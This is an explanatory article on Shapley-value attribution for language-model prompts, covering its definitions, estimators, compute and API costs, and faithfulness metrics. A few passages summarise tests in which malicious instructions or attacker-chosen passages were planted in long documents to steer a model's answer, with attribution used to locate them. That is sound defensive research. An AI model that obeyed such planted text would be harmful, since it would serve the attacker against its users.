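# The cost of Shapley attribution for language model prompts and long contexts

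## What is a Shapley value for part of a prompt?

Shapley attribution divides the credit for a language model's output among the parts of its prompt. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Machine-learning researchers later treated the features of an input as the players and the model's prediction as the earnings. For a language model, the features are pieces of text, which may range from a word to a document.

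Such scores can help explain where a model's answer came from. A model that answers a question about a long report may have found the answer on page 3, misread something on page 40, or ignored the report and relied on its training data, and a reader can't tell which from the answer alone. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, the search for text that led a model to a statement, from corroborative attribution, the search for text that supports the statement. If the model misread a sentence on page 40, that sentence led to the answer without supporting it, so only a contributive method would find it. Shapley values are contributive because they come from removing text and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. Calculating them takes a lot of computation, since every removal means running the model again.

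### Tokens, players and the value function

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Generating a response means repeatedly picking a token from that distribution and appending it to the sequence. Someone can also feed in a prompt together with a finished response and read off the probability of each response token. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response. It is usually tiny, so researchers tend to use its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

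Suppose the log-probability of a response is −12 with the full prompt and −30 with all the supporting text removed. The supporting text raises the log-probability by 18, and attribution divides that 18 among the text's parts.

A *player* is a unit of the prompt that receives a score: a token, word, sentence, passage or document. A *coalition* is the set of players left in the prompt for one run of the model. The *masked prompt* for a coalition is the prompt with every other player deleted or replaced by a filler token. Usually, only the text accompanying the user's question can be removed. The *value function* v(S) is the number the model assigns to coalition S, and each evaluation is one *model call*.

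Each part of that definition involves a choice, and different choices give different scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the missing sentences, whereas *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) replaces missing tokens with a padding token. In *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), the players are adjectives in a prompt and the value is the accuracy of the model's output rather than a probability, so an adjective gets a high score if it helps the model answer correctly.

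A larger choice is what the model does with each masked prompt. Usually, the model writes its response once, from the full prompt, and each later call measures the probability of that response given a masked prompt. To attribute a single sentence of the response, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the probability of that sentence alone, keeping the earlier part of the response unchanged.

The alternative is to let the model write a new answer for each masked prompt. Enouen and colleagues do this to avoid specifying candidate answers in advance. Because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible answers, they use only the answers the model generates. They also count any increase in an answer's probability when a token is added, but treat a decrease as zero. A token that raises an answer's probability in some coalitions and lowers it equally in others therefore gets a positive score,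 although its Shapley value would be zero. Enouen and colleagues call this modified quantity "Shapley" for short. Below, the value function is the log-probability of a fixed response unless otherwise specified.

### Leave-one-out and the redundant sentences

The obvious way to score a player is to remove it and measure how much the value drops. This *leave-one-out score* is v(N) − v(N without i) for player i, where N is the set of all players. Scoring every player takes one call for the full prompt and one more for each player.

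Leave-one-out scoring fails when a prompt repeats information. Suppose a prompt asks when a bridge opened and supplies three sentences. Sentence A gives the year, B gives the same year in other words, and C describes the colour of the paint. Let the value be 1 if A or B is present and 0 if neither is. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, because the other still supplies the year. Removing C changes nothing either. All three sentences therefore score 0, even though A and B each answer the question and C does not.

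Yet removing A and B together lowers the value from 1 to 0. A's effect appears only in prompts that already lack B. The change v(S with i) − v(S) when player i joins coalition S is called i's *marginal contribution* to S. Leave-one-out computes only one marginal contribution per player, the one where all the other players are already present.

The *Shapley value* of a player is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the players could be added. With three sentences as the players, there are six orders, and each row below shows what each sentence contributes in one of them.

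| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **1/2** | **1/2** | **0** |

In a random ordering, whichever of A and B comes first gets the credit, and each comes first half the time. So A and B get 1/2 each and C gets nothing, which is surely what most people would want. This is the reason to evaluate coalitions other than the nearly full ones.

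### The formula and its axioms

With n players, the calculation in the table becomes

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ over all orders of [ v(players before i, with i) − v(players before i) ].

Many orders share the same set of earlier players, so it is possible to group them and sum over coalitions instead:

φ(i) = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

Here |S| is the number of players in S. The weight is the fraction of the n! possible arrival orders in which the members of S come first, in any of |S|! orders, followed by i and then the remaining players, in any of (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the same weight as 1/n divided by the number of coalitions of size |S| among the other n − 1 players. This is the probability of drawing S by picking a size from 0 to n − 1 uniformly at random, then a random coalition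 of that size. For sentence A, the four possible coalitions are the empty one (weight 1/3), B alone (1/6), C alone (1/6), and B with C (1/3). A adds 1 to the empty coalition and to C alone, and nothing to the others, so its value is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, as before.

Why this average and not some other? Shapley's answer was a proof that only one rule satisfies a short list of requirements, or axioms. In the usual modern version there are four:

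- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the whole effect, v(N) − v(empty). In the earlier example they must total 18.
- **Symmetry.** Two players that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
- **Null player.** A player that never changes the value gets zero.
- **Additivity.** If the value function is the sum of two others, each player's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

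Sources state the axioms in slightly different ways. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists three, with the null-player requirement included in efficiency. Game theorists also usually set v(empty) = 0, but a language model gives a response some probability even when all the supporting text is removed. Subtracting that baseline from every value makes v(empty) zero and leaves every marginal contribution unchanged.

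Additivity is useful for text because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. A prompt sentence's score for the whole response is therefore the sum of its scores for the individual response tokens. *TokenShapley* (2025) relies on this property to compute scores for a whole response from scores for single tokens.

The axioms govern how the total is divided. They don't show that the chosen value function measures the right thing. There are also objections to using the Shapley value for language models at all.

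### The Banzhaf value

The *Banzhaf value* keeps the marginal contributions and changes the weights. Every coalition of the other players counts equally, so each has weight 1/2^(n−1):

β(i) = (1/2^(n−1)) × Σ over all S without i of [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The Banzhaf value again gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in the bridge example. The two values diverge as the number of players grows, because most coalitions are medium-sized. With 100 players, roughly 95% of the coalitions that could precede a given player contain between 40 and 59 of the other 99. The Banzhaf value therefore describes how the model behaves with about half the text removed, while the Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight, from nearly empty prompts to nearly full ones.

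*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) surveys such measures and compares which axioms each one satisfies. Leave-one-out and Banzhaf both meet symmetry and the null-player requirement, but fail efficiency. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), the Banzhaf value instead satisfies 2-efficiency, meaning that if two players merge into one, the merged player's score equals the sum of the two old ones. A few small games illustrate these differences. The two three-sentence games are adapted from *Dimensions of Power*, with sentences as the players.

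| Game | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each | Banzhaf, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences, either one suffices | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two sentences, the answer needs both | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three sentences, the answer needs all | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Ten sentences, any one suffices | 0 | 1/10 | 1/512 |
| Three sentences, any one or two work, all three together fail | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If a prompt contains ten copies of the same fact, each copy has a Banzhaf value close to zero, because a random half of the prompt almost always contains another copy. The ten Shapley values must still add up to 1 because of the efficiency property.

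However, the table also shows that Shapley values can hide how sentences interact. They are the same for two sentences that duplicate each other as for two sentences that are useful only together, while leave-one-out scores distinguish these cases. In the last game, each sentence helps when it is added first and hurts when it is added last. These effects cancel, so all the Shapley values are zero even though every sentence makes a difference.

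### Two standard estimators

Computing Shapley values exactly requires the value of every coalition, and n players form 2^n coalitions. If the players are 20 sentences, there are 1,048,576 coalitions. In practice, people estimate Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, and two methods are standard.

*Permutation sampling* follows the definition. It draws a random order, starts from the empty coalition, adds the players one at a time, and records how much the value changes at each step. One pass takes n + 1 model calls and yields one marginal contribution for every player. The method repeats this with new orders and averages the results. Within each pass the changes add up to v(N) − v(empty), so the estimates satisfy efficiency for any number of orders. They are also correct on average, but single passes are noisy. In the bridge example, one pass gives A either 0 or 1, while the true value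 is 1/2. After 100 passes the standard error is still 0.05.

*KernelSHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turns the problem into a regression. It fits a simple additive function to the value function: a constant, plus one coefficient for each player in the coalition. The fit minimises the squared error over coalitions, with a coalition of size s carrying the weight

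(n − 1) / [ (number of coalitions of size s) × s × (n − s) ].

For the empty and full coalitions this weight is infinite, which forces the function to match the model exactly at both ends and so enforces efficiency. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every coalition included, the coefficients are the Shapley values. The bridge example bears this out. All six coalitions of one or two sentences carry the same weight, and the best fit whose coefficients add up to 1 is 1/2, 1/2 and 0. (It isn't a good fit. It predicts 1/2 for A alone, where the true value is 1. No additive function can represent "either one suffices".)

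To save calls, KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probability proportional to their weights and fits the regression to the sample. This heavily favors small and large coalitions. With 100 players, the total weight on coalitions of size 1 is about 25 times that on coalitions of size 50. A least-squares fit that weights all coalitions equally gives Banzhaf values instead of Shapley values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also fit a linear function to masked prompts, but they sample coalitions uniformly and add a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero, so their scores are not Shapley values.

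The regression is attractive because it uses every call to estimate every player's score. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports much more accurate estimates from penalised regression than from averaging over sampled orders, in tests on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used only 3 of 100. Covert and Lee later proved that KernelSHAP converges to the true values as the sample grows. They could not prove it unbiased, but in their experiments the bias was negligible and nearly all the error came from random variation. They also found that pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, the set of players it left out, improves the estimates with little extra computation.

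On text, the random variation can be severe. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran both estimators on BERT classifiers, which are small language models by current standards, with five random seeds each. On restaurant reviews, KernelSHAP with 200 masked inputs gave token rankings with an average correlation of only 0.16 between seeds, and about one of the five top-ranked tokens was the same from one run to the next. The correlation rose to 0.37 with 2,000 masked inputs and 0.63 with 8,000. Permutation sampling with the default setting of 25 reached 0.84, but took 184 seconds per review, compared with 3.5 seconds for the 200-sample KernelSHAP. Neither estimator is always better, since on a second dataset, of sentence pairs, the 8,000-sample KernelSHAP matched permutation sampling and took less time. In both datasets,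 the rankings became less stable as the text got longer, and were already markedly less stable at 20 tokens.

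## Why does the cost rise with prompt length and generated output?

A longer prompt makes Shapley attribution more expensive in two ways. There are more players to score, which takes more model calls, and each call has more text to process. The bill is roughly

calls per explanation × tokens per call × cost per token × number of outputs to explain.

### Calls per explanation

Computing exact Shapley values for n players takes 2^n calls, which is practical only when n is very small. *Shapley in Context* (2026) gives the example of risk disclosures published by large American companies, which average about 13.5 pages but have only five headings. If each heading is a player, a language model has to score only 32 versions of the disclosure.

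A literal implementation of the Shapley formula makes more calls than that. Each marginal contribution needs two values, and running the model again for each one takes n × 2^n calls. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, store each coalition's value the first time they compute it, which reduces the number to 2^n. This cuts 10,240 calls to 1,024 for ten players, but for 4,000 players, 2^n is still a number with 1,205 digits. Even with this caching, running time grew exponentially in their tests, in which GPT-4.1 mini suggested a diagnosis from 4 to 10 symptoms, with each symptom as a player.

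Permutation sampling takes m × (n + 1) calls for m passes over n players. KernelSHAP lets the user choose the number of calls, but its regression has n coefficients, so it needs about n different coalitions for a unique solution unless it adds an assumption about the coefficients. The minimum number of calls therefore grows in proportion to the number of players with either estimator.

### Tokens per call

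A model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it processes. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the common approximation that one forward pass (a single run of the model over its input) takes 2 × P × T operations for P parameters and T tokens. The factor of 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. An 8-billion-parameter model processing 100,000 tokens therefore does about 1.6 × 10^15 operations.

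That approximation leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide), attention adds about 2 × 32 × 4,096 × T² operations for T tokens. This term equals the parameter term at around 61,000 tokens and is 1.6 times as large at 100,000 tokens.

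Attention also prevents savings from putting several masked prompts into one call. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) points out that joining prompts adds comparisons between them, and that the computation grows with the square of their combined length.

Now suppose a prompt has L tokens and each player has t tokens, so that n = L/t. Because the coalition grows from nothing to the full prompt during a permutation pass, the average call contains half the prompt. One pass therefore reads about

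(L / t) × (L / 2) = L² / (2t) tokens.

At a fixed player size t, doubling the prompt length L quadruples the number of tokens read. Attention adds a term proportional to L³/t, which dominates for very long prompts, so compute grows at least with the square of the prompt length. Halving the player size for the same prompt only doubles compute.

The average of half a prompt per call assumes that masking deletes text. Enouen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues instead replace masked text with padding, which keeps the prompt at full length. Unless the software skips the padding, every call takes as much computation as the full prompt, and the pass takes at least twice as much as it would with deletion.

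Leave-one-out scoring makes about as many calls as one permutation pass but processes more text, because each call contains nearly the whole prompt. Liu and colleagues give its operation count as 2 × P × t × n × (n − 1), about twice the parameter term for one permutation pass. However, leave-one-out needs no repetition, whereas one permutation is rarely enough.

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) timed both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with 100-word passages as the players, on a server with four A100 GPUs. The times below are averages per explained output.

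| Documents | Average words | Leave-one-out | Shapley, 5 permutations | Shapley, 20 permutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMSum (meeting transcripts) | 10,614 | 182 s | 418 s | 1,703 s |
| MuSiQue (Wikipedia paragraphs) | 11,214 | 192 s | 456 s | 1,876 s |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 18,409 | 464 s | 1,043 s | 4,280 s |

Five permutations took between 2.2 and 2.4 times as long as leave-one-out, and counting tokens predicts 2.5. The growth with length is a looser fit. The NarrativeQA stories are 64% longer than the MuSiQue documents, so a square law predicts 2.7 times the cost, and the measured ratio was 2.3. The word counts describe the full datasets, though, while the timings come from the first 100 documents of each, so nobody should read much into the gap. (For NarrativeQA with 20 permutations, Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 4,564 seconds. Either way, explaining one answer took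 more than an hour.)

These documents are only about a tenth to a fifth of Llama 3.1 8B's maximum prompt length, and the players are whole passages. With longer texts or smaller players, the times become impractical; Enouen and colleagues measured 12 to 20 hours in their tests.

### A priced example

A prompt of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, contains 4,000 sentences if each has 25 tokens. One permutation pass requires 4,001 model calls averaging 50,000 tokens each, or about 200 million input tokens in total.

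In autumn 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed a rate of $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5. The table applies that rate to this prompt, to one a tenth as long, and to the same prompt with tokens as the players.

| Prompt | Players | Calls per pass | Tokens read per pass | 1 permutation | 100 permutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 400 sentences | 401 | 2 million | $8 | $800 |
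| 100,000 tokens | 4,000 sentences | 4,001 | 200 million | $800 | $80,000 |
| 100,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 100,001 | 5 billion | $20,000 | $2 million |

Reading the full prompt once costs $0.40. One permutation pass over its sentences costs 2,000 times as much, and 100 passes cost 200,000 times as much.

The total cost varies widely between models. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens for shorter contexts, which makes one sentence-level pass $2,000. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, so the same pass costs about $20. But the resulting scores describe Haiku's behaviour, so someone who wants to know why Opus gave an answer can't use them without checking that the two models respond to missing text in the same way.

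Both companies halve their prices for batch jobs, which don't need an immediate answer. Permutation sampling suits batch jobs because the user can draw all the random orders and write all the masked prompts in advance. At batch rates, 100 permutations over the sentences still cost $40,000 with Opus 5.5. None of these figures include the discounts for text that several prompts share.

They also leave out the user's question and the response, which every call must include. A question and response totaling 500 tokens add about 2 million tokens, or $8, to each sentence-level pass.

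Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one on most of its recent models, so customers don't directly pay for the quadratic growth in attention compute. Their bill for a permutation pass therefore rises only with the square of the prompt length. But OpenAI doubles the input rate for long contexts on GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 becomes five times as expensive once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens.

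### How many permutations are enough?

An explanation can cost $800 or $80,000, depending on how much random variation the user can tolerate. Yang and colleagues (2023) measured this variation in tests on BERT by comparing token rankings across five random seeds. They used 500 Yelp restaurant reviews and 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

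| Estimator | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: top-10 tokens shared | Yelp: seconds per input | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: top-10 tokens shared | MNLI: seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 4.4 | 33 | 0.52 | 6.1 | 20 |
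| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 6.9 | 123 | 0.76 | 7.7 | 89 |
| 25 sampled permutations | 0.84 | 7.0 | 184 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 128 |

Running times are a better guide than the sample sizes in the table, which aren't comparable. A KernelSHAP sample is one call, while a permutation takes about one call per token, so 25 permutations of a 150-token review would need roughly 3,775 calls.

On Yelp, repeated runs of KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples agreed on the top ten tokens about as often as repeated runs of permutation sampling did, but KernelSHAP's full rankings were clearly less correlated. Much of its instability must therefore be among the less important tokens, which matters little to someone who only wants to find the words behind a classification.

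Attribution rankings can be unstable even when numerical errors are small. With 25 KernelSHAP samples on Yelp, the mean squared difference between runs rounded to zero, yet the rankings were almost unrelated. If most scores are close to zero, small errors are enough to reorder them. A benchmark that reports only a Shapley estimator's average error might not reveal this instability.

Attribution rankings become less stable as the text gets longer. Yang and colleagues suggest this happens because a few words or phrases often decide a classification, and a random sample is less likely to include any particular phrase when the text contains many. If so, keeping the rankings equally stable requires more calls per player as the prompt gets longer, and the total cost grows faster than the square of the prompt length. The L²/(2t) formula covers only one permutation and can't be used to work out how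 many a prompt needs.

The experiment took more than 2,000 hours on one A100 GPU, so the researchers trained a second network to predict the scores. Because BERT is small and its inputs are short, the exact correlations probably don't carry over to current language models.

In the more recent timing tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues inserted a malicious instruction at five random places in each document, then measured what proportion of the five highest-scoring passages contained part of it. With 5 permutations the proportion was 0.68 on MuSiQue, 0.71 on NarrativeQA and 0.79 on QMSum. With 20 permutations it rose to 0.95, 0.93 and 0.98. They didn't repeat the runs with different seeds, so the results show accuracy on one task but not stability. The task was also fairly easy, since each copy of the instruction could usually change the answer on its own. Even so, 5 permutations were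 too few, and 20 would cost $16,000 in the sentence-level example.

### One response, many statements

The last factor is the number of outputs to explain. If the response is fixed, explaining more statements in it takes no extra calls, because each call already gives the log-probability of every response token, and the user can add these up separately for each statement. For a long response with twenty statements, the same 4,001 calls are enough to attribute all of them.

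A new response requires new calls, even if the prompt is the same, because the earlier calls measured the probability of different text. A service that explained every answer would pay the full price each time. At one permutation per answer, explaining the answers to 1,000 questions about the 100,000-token prompt would cost $800,000.

### What changes when the model writes a new answer each time

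The calculations so far assume that the model only scores a response it has already written. If it instead writes a new response for each masked prompt, each call takes longer, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel but has to generate a new response one token at a time.

Generated tokens also cost five times as much as input tokens at the standard rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This adds little to the total cost when prompts are long and answers are short. With Opus 5.5, a 500-token answer to each of the 4,001 masked prompts adds up to 2 million output tokens and costs $40, compared with $800 for reading the prompts.

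Reasoning models can add to the cost because they write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. If the model generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning per call, and the provider bills them as output, the pass costs another $800. Naudot and colleagues identify reasoning models as a growing difficulty for any attribution method that relies on repeated runs.

Shapley attribution must then turn each new answer into a number. For a classifier, the probability of one of its fixed labels is an obvious value function, but a language model has no fixed set of answers, and two masked prompts may produce the same fact in different words. *llmSHAP* uses a small embedding model to calculate how similar a coalition's answer is to the original answer, and that similarity is the coalition's value. For models that don't reveal probabilities, Wang and colleagues use BLEU, a measure of how many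 word sequences two texts share.

Both measures make the calculation possible, but they change what the scores mean. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1923" share most of their words, so BLEU treats them as similar even though the user asked only about the year. BLEU works better when the target is short and distinctive. In one test on GPT-4o mini, Wang and colleagues hid two passages that together made the model give an answer the attacker had chosen. Their search method, with BLEU as the value function, found 95% of the planted text.

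Language models usually pick tokens at random, so the same masked prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. Naudot and colleagues proved that this added noise can break efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the whole effect. The Shapley formula adds the value of most coalitions in some places and subtracts it in others, and these terms cancel only if the value is the same each time.

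In a prompt with two sentences, A and B, the value of A alone enters A's score with a weight of +1/2 and B's score with a weight of −1/2. If the program runs the model separately to measure this value for each score, and gets 0.9 when computing A's score and 0.7 when computing B's, the sum of the two scores will be 0.1 too high.

Storing the first value and reusing it restores the efficiency property. But the stored value is a single random draw, and Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing it may make the model seem less random to users than it is. Averaging several answers for each coalition reduces the noise, but averaging ten takes ten times as many calls. Permutation sampling partly avoids the problem because each pass runs the model once per coalition and uses the result for two neighbouring players. The changes within a pass therefore still add up, although the individual scores are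 noisy.

Fixing the response removes this randomness, which is a strong reason to prefer it, but it works less well for reasoning models. Suppose the model's reasoning quotes the crucial sentence from the prompt and then gives the answer. If the reasoning stays in place after the sentence is removed from the prompt, the answer may be as probable as before, and the sentence would score close to zero. Scoring the reasoning together with the answer avoids that, but the value then depends on the exact wording of thousands of tokens that the user may not care about. Ideally, the value would be the probability of the answer summed over every possible chain of reasoning, but in practice this can only be estimated by generating many chains for each masked prompt.

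Finally, a user needs access to the probability of a chosen response, and commercial interfaces often don't provide it. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". A second user, replying in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, dates this restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A third user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the interface returns log-probabilities for GPT-5.1 when reasoning is switched off.

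These reports come from users and concern models older than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI may have changed the rules since. But the probabilities in the third thread are for text the model has just generated. Attribution with a fixed response needs the probability of text the user supplies, under thousands of prompts that might have led the model to write something else. Without those probabilities, the user of a closed model has to either generate new answers and compare them, which costs more and adds noise, or study a model whose weights are public.

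## How is the faithfulness of an attribution measured?

At $80,000 for one explanation, nearly everyone will use a cheaper method, and its scores then need checking. Researchers tend to call good scores faithful, but they use the word in three ways. Faithful scores may match the exact Shapley values, predict what the model does when parts of the prompt are missing, or point to the sentences a person would cite as evidence. The second meaning is the one used here. Scores can do well by one meaning and badly by another, even for a three-sentence prompt.

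### A three-sentence example

In the earlier bridge prompt, A and B each give the year and C describes the paint. This time the model answers, "The bridge opened to traffic in 1932," reusing the phrase "opened to traffic" from C. Including A, B or both raises the answer's log-probability by 6, and including C raises it by another 2. With v(empty) set to 0, the full prompt has a value of 8.

The table compares three sets of scores for this prompt. The single permutation pass adds the sentences in the order A, C, B. The measures are defined below.

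| Measure | Exact Shapley | Leave-one-out | One permutation pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for A, B, C | 3, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 6, 0, 2 |
| Mean squared error against Shapley | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Rank correlation with Shapley | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Top-1 drop | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Top-2 drop | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear datamodeling score | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| R², all eight masks | 0.42 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| R², at most one sentence removed | −5 | 1 | −11 |
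| Sentences giving the year in the top 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

### Closeness to the exact Shapley value

The mean squared error is (1/n) × Σ (estimate for i − φ(i))², summed over the n players. Spearman's rank correlation is the correlation between the ranks of the two lists of scores, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Leave-one-out and the single pass have the same squared error here, although leave-one-out misses both sentences that give the year and the single pass finds one. Their rank correlations do differ. However, rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors, and scores close to zero can dominate it.

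The exact values are out of reach for long prompts, so the reference has to be an estimate from many permutations. That reference has errors of its own. If it is correct on average and its errors are independent of the method's, then

expected measured error = method's true error + variance of the reference.

In the example, a reference built from 100 passes has a standard error of 0.3 for A and B, so even the exact Shapley values would appear to have a mean squared error of 0.06.

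Noise matters more for rankings. In the Yelp tests by Yang and colleagues, separate runs of 25 permutations had a rank correlation of 0.84. By the usual correction for measurement noise, the exact values would correlate with one run at only about 0.92, the square root of 0.84, so a method that reaches 0.9 against that run might be almost perfect. A method can also look more accurate than it is if it reuses the reference's masked prompts, because it then shares the reference's sampling errors. It therefore helps to know how well two independent references agree.

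Reference values for long prompts also take a lot of computation, which may be why so much of this research measures the effect of removing text instead. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) compares a new search method with SHAP, a Shapley estimator, by removing the segments each ranks highest. In one test, removing the top three lowered the response's average log-likelihood by 0.917 for the new method, 0.879 for SHAP and 0.107 for a random choice. The new method did best, but the test doesn't show whether its scores are close to Shapley values.

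### Predicting the effect of removing text

That test is an example of the *top-k drop*:

top-k drop = v(N) − v(N without the k highest-scoring players).

Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who used this measure to evaluate ContextCite, point out that no method can beat leave-one-out at k = 1, since its top-ranked player is by definition the one whose removal causes the largest drop. In the bridge example, leave-one-out ranks C first, and removing C causes a drop of 2. The exact Shapley values rank A or B first, and removing either one alone causes no drop. At k = 2, removing the top two players by Shapley value, A and B, causes a drop of 6, compared with 2 for leave-one-out. The measure also ignores the order of players below the top k, so with k = 5 and 4,000 sentences, the other 3,995 could be ranked in any order without changing the result.

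In real prompts too, the top-k drop can be small for useful text if other text contains the same information. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested cybersecurity questions with six passages each and measured accuracy rather than log-probability. They calculated what fraction of the accuracy gained from the full context the top-ranked passages recover on their own, and what fraction is lost when those passages are removed. On Qwen3 32B, ContextCite's top passage recovered 0.57 of the gain on its own, but removing it lost only 0.07, because the other passages could supply the same information.

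The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests all the scores at once. It draws random masks, adds up the scores of the players left in each masked prompt, and computes the rank correlation between these sums and the response's actual probabilities given those prompts. Because only ranks count, probabilities and log-probabilities give the same LDS. Doubling every score also leaves the LDS unchanged, so a high LDS doesn't mean that removing a sentence with a score of 3 lowers the log-probability by 3. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses both the top-k drop and the LDS, and applies them to a reasoning model's intermediate thoughts as well as to its prompt.

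*R²* does test the size of the predictions. Let p(S) be the predicted value of coalition S, which for additive scores can be v(N) minus the scores of the removed players. Then

R² = 1 − Σ (v(S) − p(S))² / Σ (v(S) − average v)²,

where both sums run over the tested masks. Perfect predictions give 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. Shapley values can fall below 0 because they aren't chosen to minimise this error. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, compute R² on 10,000 random masks per input. For the 100,000-token prompt priced earlier, that many half-length prompts would cost $2,000 with Claude Opus 5.5, just to check one explanation.

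The result depends heavily on which masks the test uses. In the bridge example, the Shapley values have an R² of 0.42 over all eight masks and leave-one-out has −0.16. If the test removes at most one sentence, leave-one-out predicts perfectly and the Shapley values have an R² of −5. The second test is more relevant to someone who wants to know what happens when one document is deleted, but most tests draw masks uniformly, and in a long prompt nearly all uniform masks remove about half the text. Uniform masks also favour Banzhaf values, which fit them best once the predictions include a suitable constant, so a good Banzhaf estimate can score higher than the exact Shapley values. Adding a constant of 1.5 to every prediction from the Shapley values in the example raises their R² from 0.42 to 0.71 but doesn't change their LDS.

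Trinh and colleagues argue that removal tests favour methods built in the same way as the test. The top-1 drop resembles leave-one-out, which AttriBoT approximates, and the LDS resembles the regression in ContextCite. Some of their results fit this argument. When Qwen3 8B summarised news articles, AttriBoT had the higher top-1 drop, 105 to 52, and ContextCite had the higher LDS, 0.94 to 0.87. But when Llama 3 8B answered questions about Wikipedia articles, ContextCite scored higher on both measures, with a top-1 drop of 64 to AttriBoT's 39. No method can have a larger top-1 drop than exact leave-one-out, so AttriBoT's approximations were presumably poor there.

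A fair test must also measure the same quantity that the method explained. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used Integrated Gradients, which calculates scores from the model's gradients, to explain three versions of the same output on 120 questions: a token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability), its log-probability and its probability. The three rankings of the prompt tokens correlated with one another at only 0.47 to 0.62. So a method that explains logits could fail a test on probabilities even if it explains logits correctly.

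A correct total is also not a reliable sign of faithfulness. Integrated Gradients has its own version of the efficiency axiom, and Nguyen found that the size of its violations correlated only weakly with performance on two removal tests (−0.26 and −0.22). In the bridge example, the scores from the single permutation pass add up to exactly 8, but their predictions are still worse than guessing the average.

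The way a test removes text can also affect its results. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports consistent results when different generators replace tokens with natural alternatives, but inconsistent results with other kinds of replacement.

### Finding the evidence a person would cite

Some datasets come with evidence that people have marked. HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, has labels for the sentences needed to answer each one. Kang and colleagues score groups of sentences and calculate

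recovery at r = (1/r) × Σ (labelled sentences in group i / all sentences in group i),

summed over the r highest-scoring groups. If every group is a single sentence, this is the fraction of the top r sentences that have labels. It doesn't directly penalise a method for missing a labelled sentence, so it is closer to precision than to recall.

A method can also score poorly here for correctly identifying what influenced the model. Sentence C made the bridge answer more likely, but no sensible person would cite it for the year. Conversely, if a model learned the answer in training, a person would still cite the sentence that states it, even though removing that sentence changes little.

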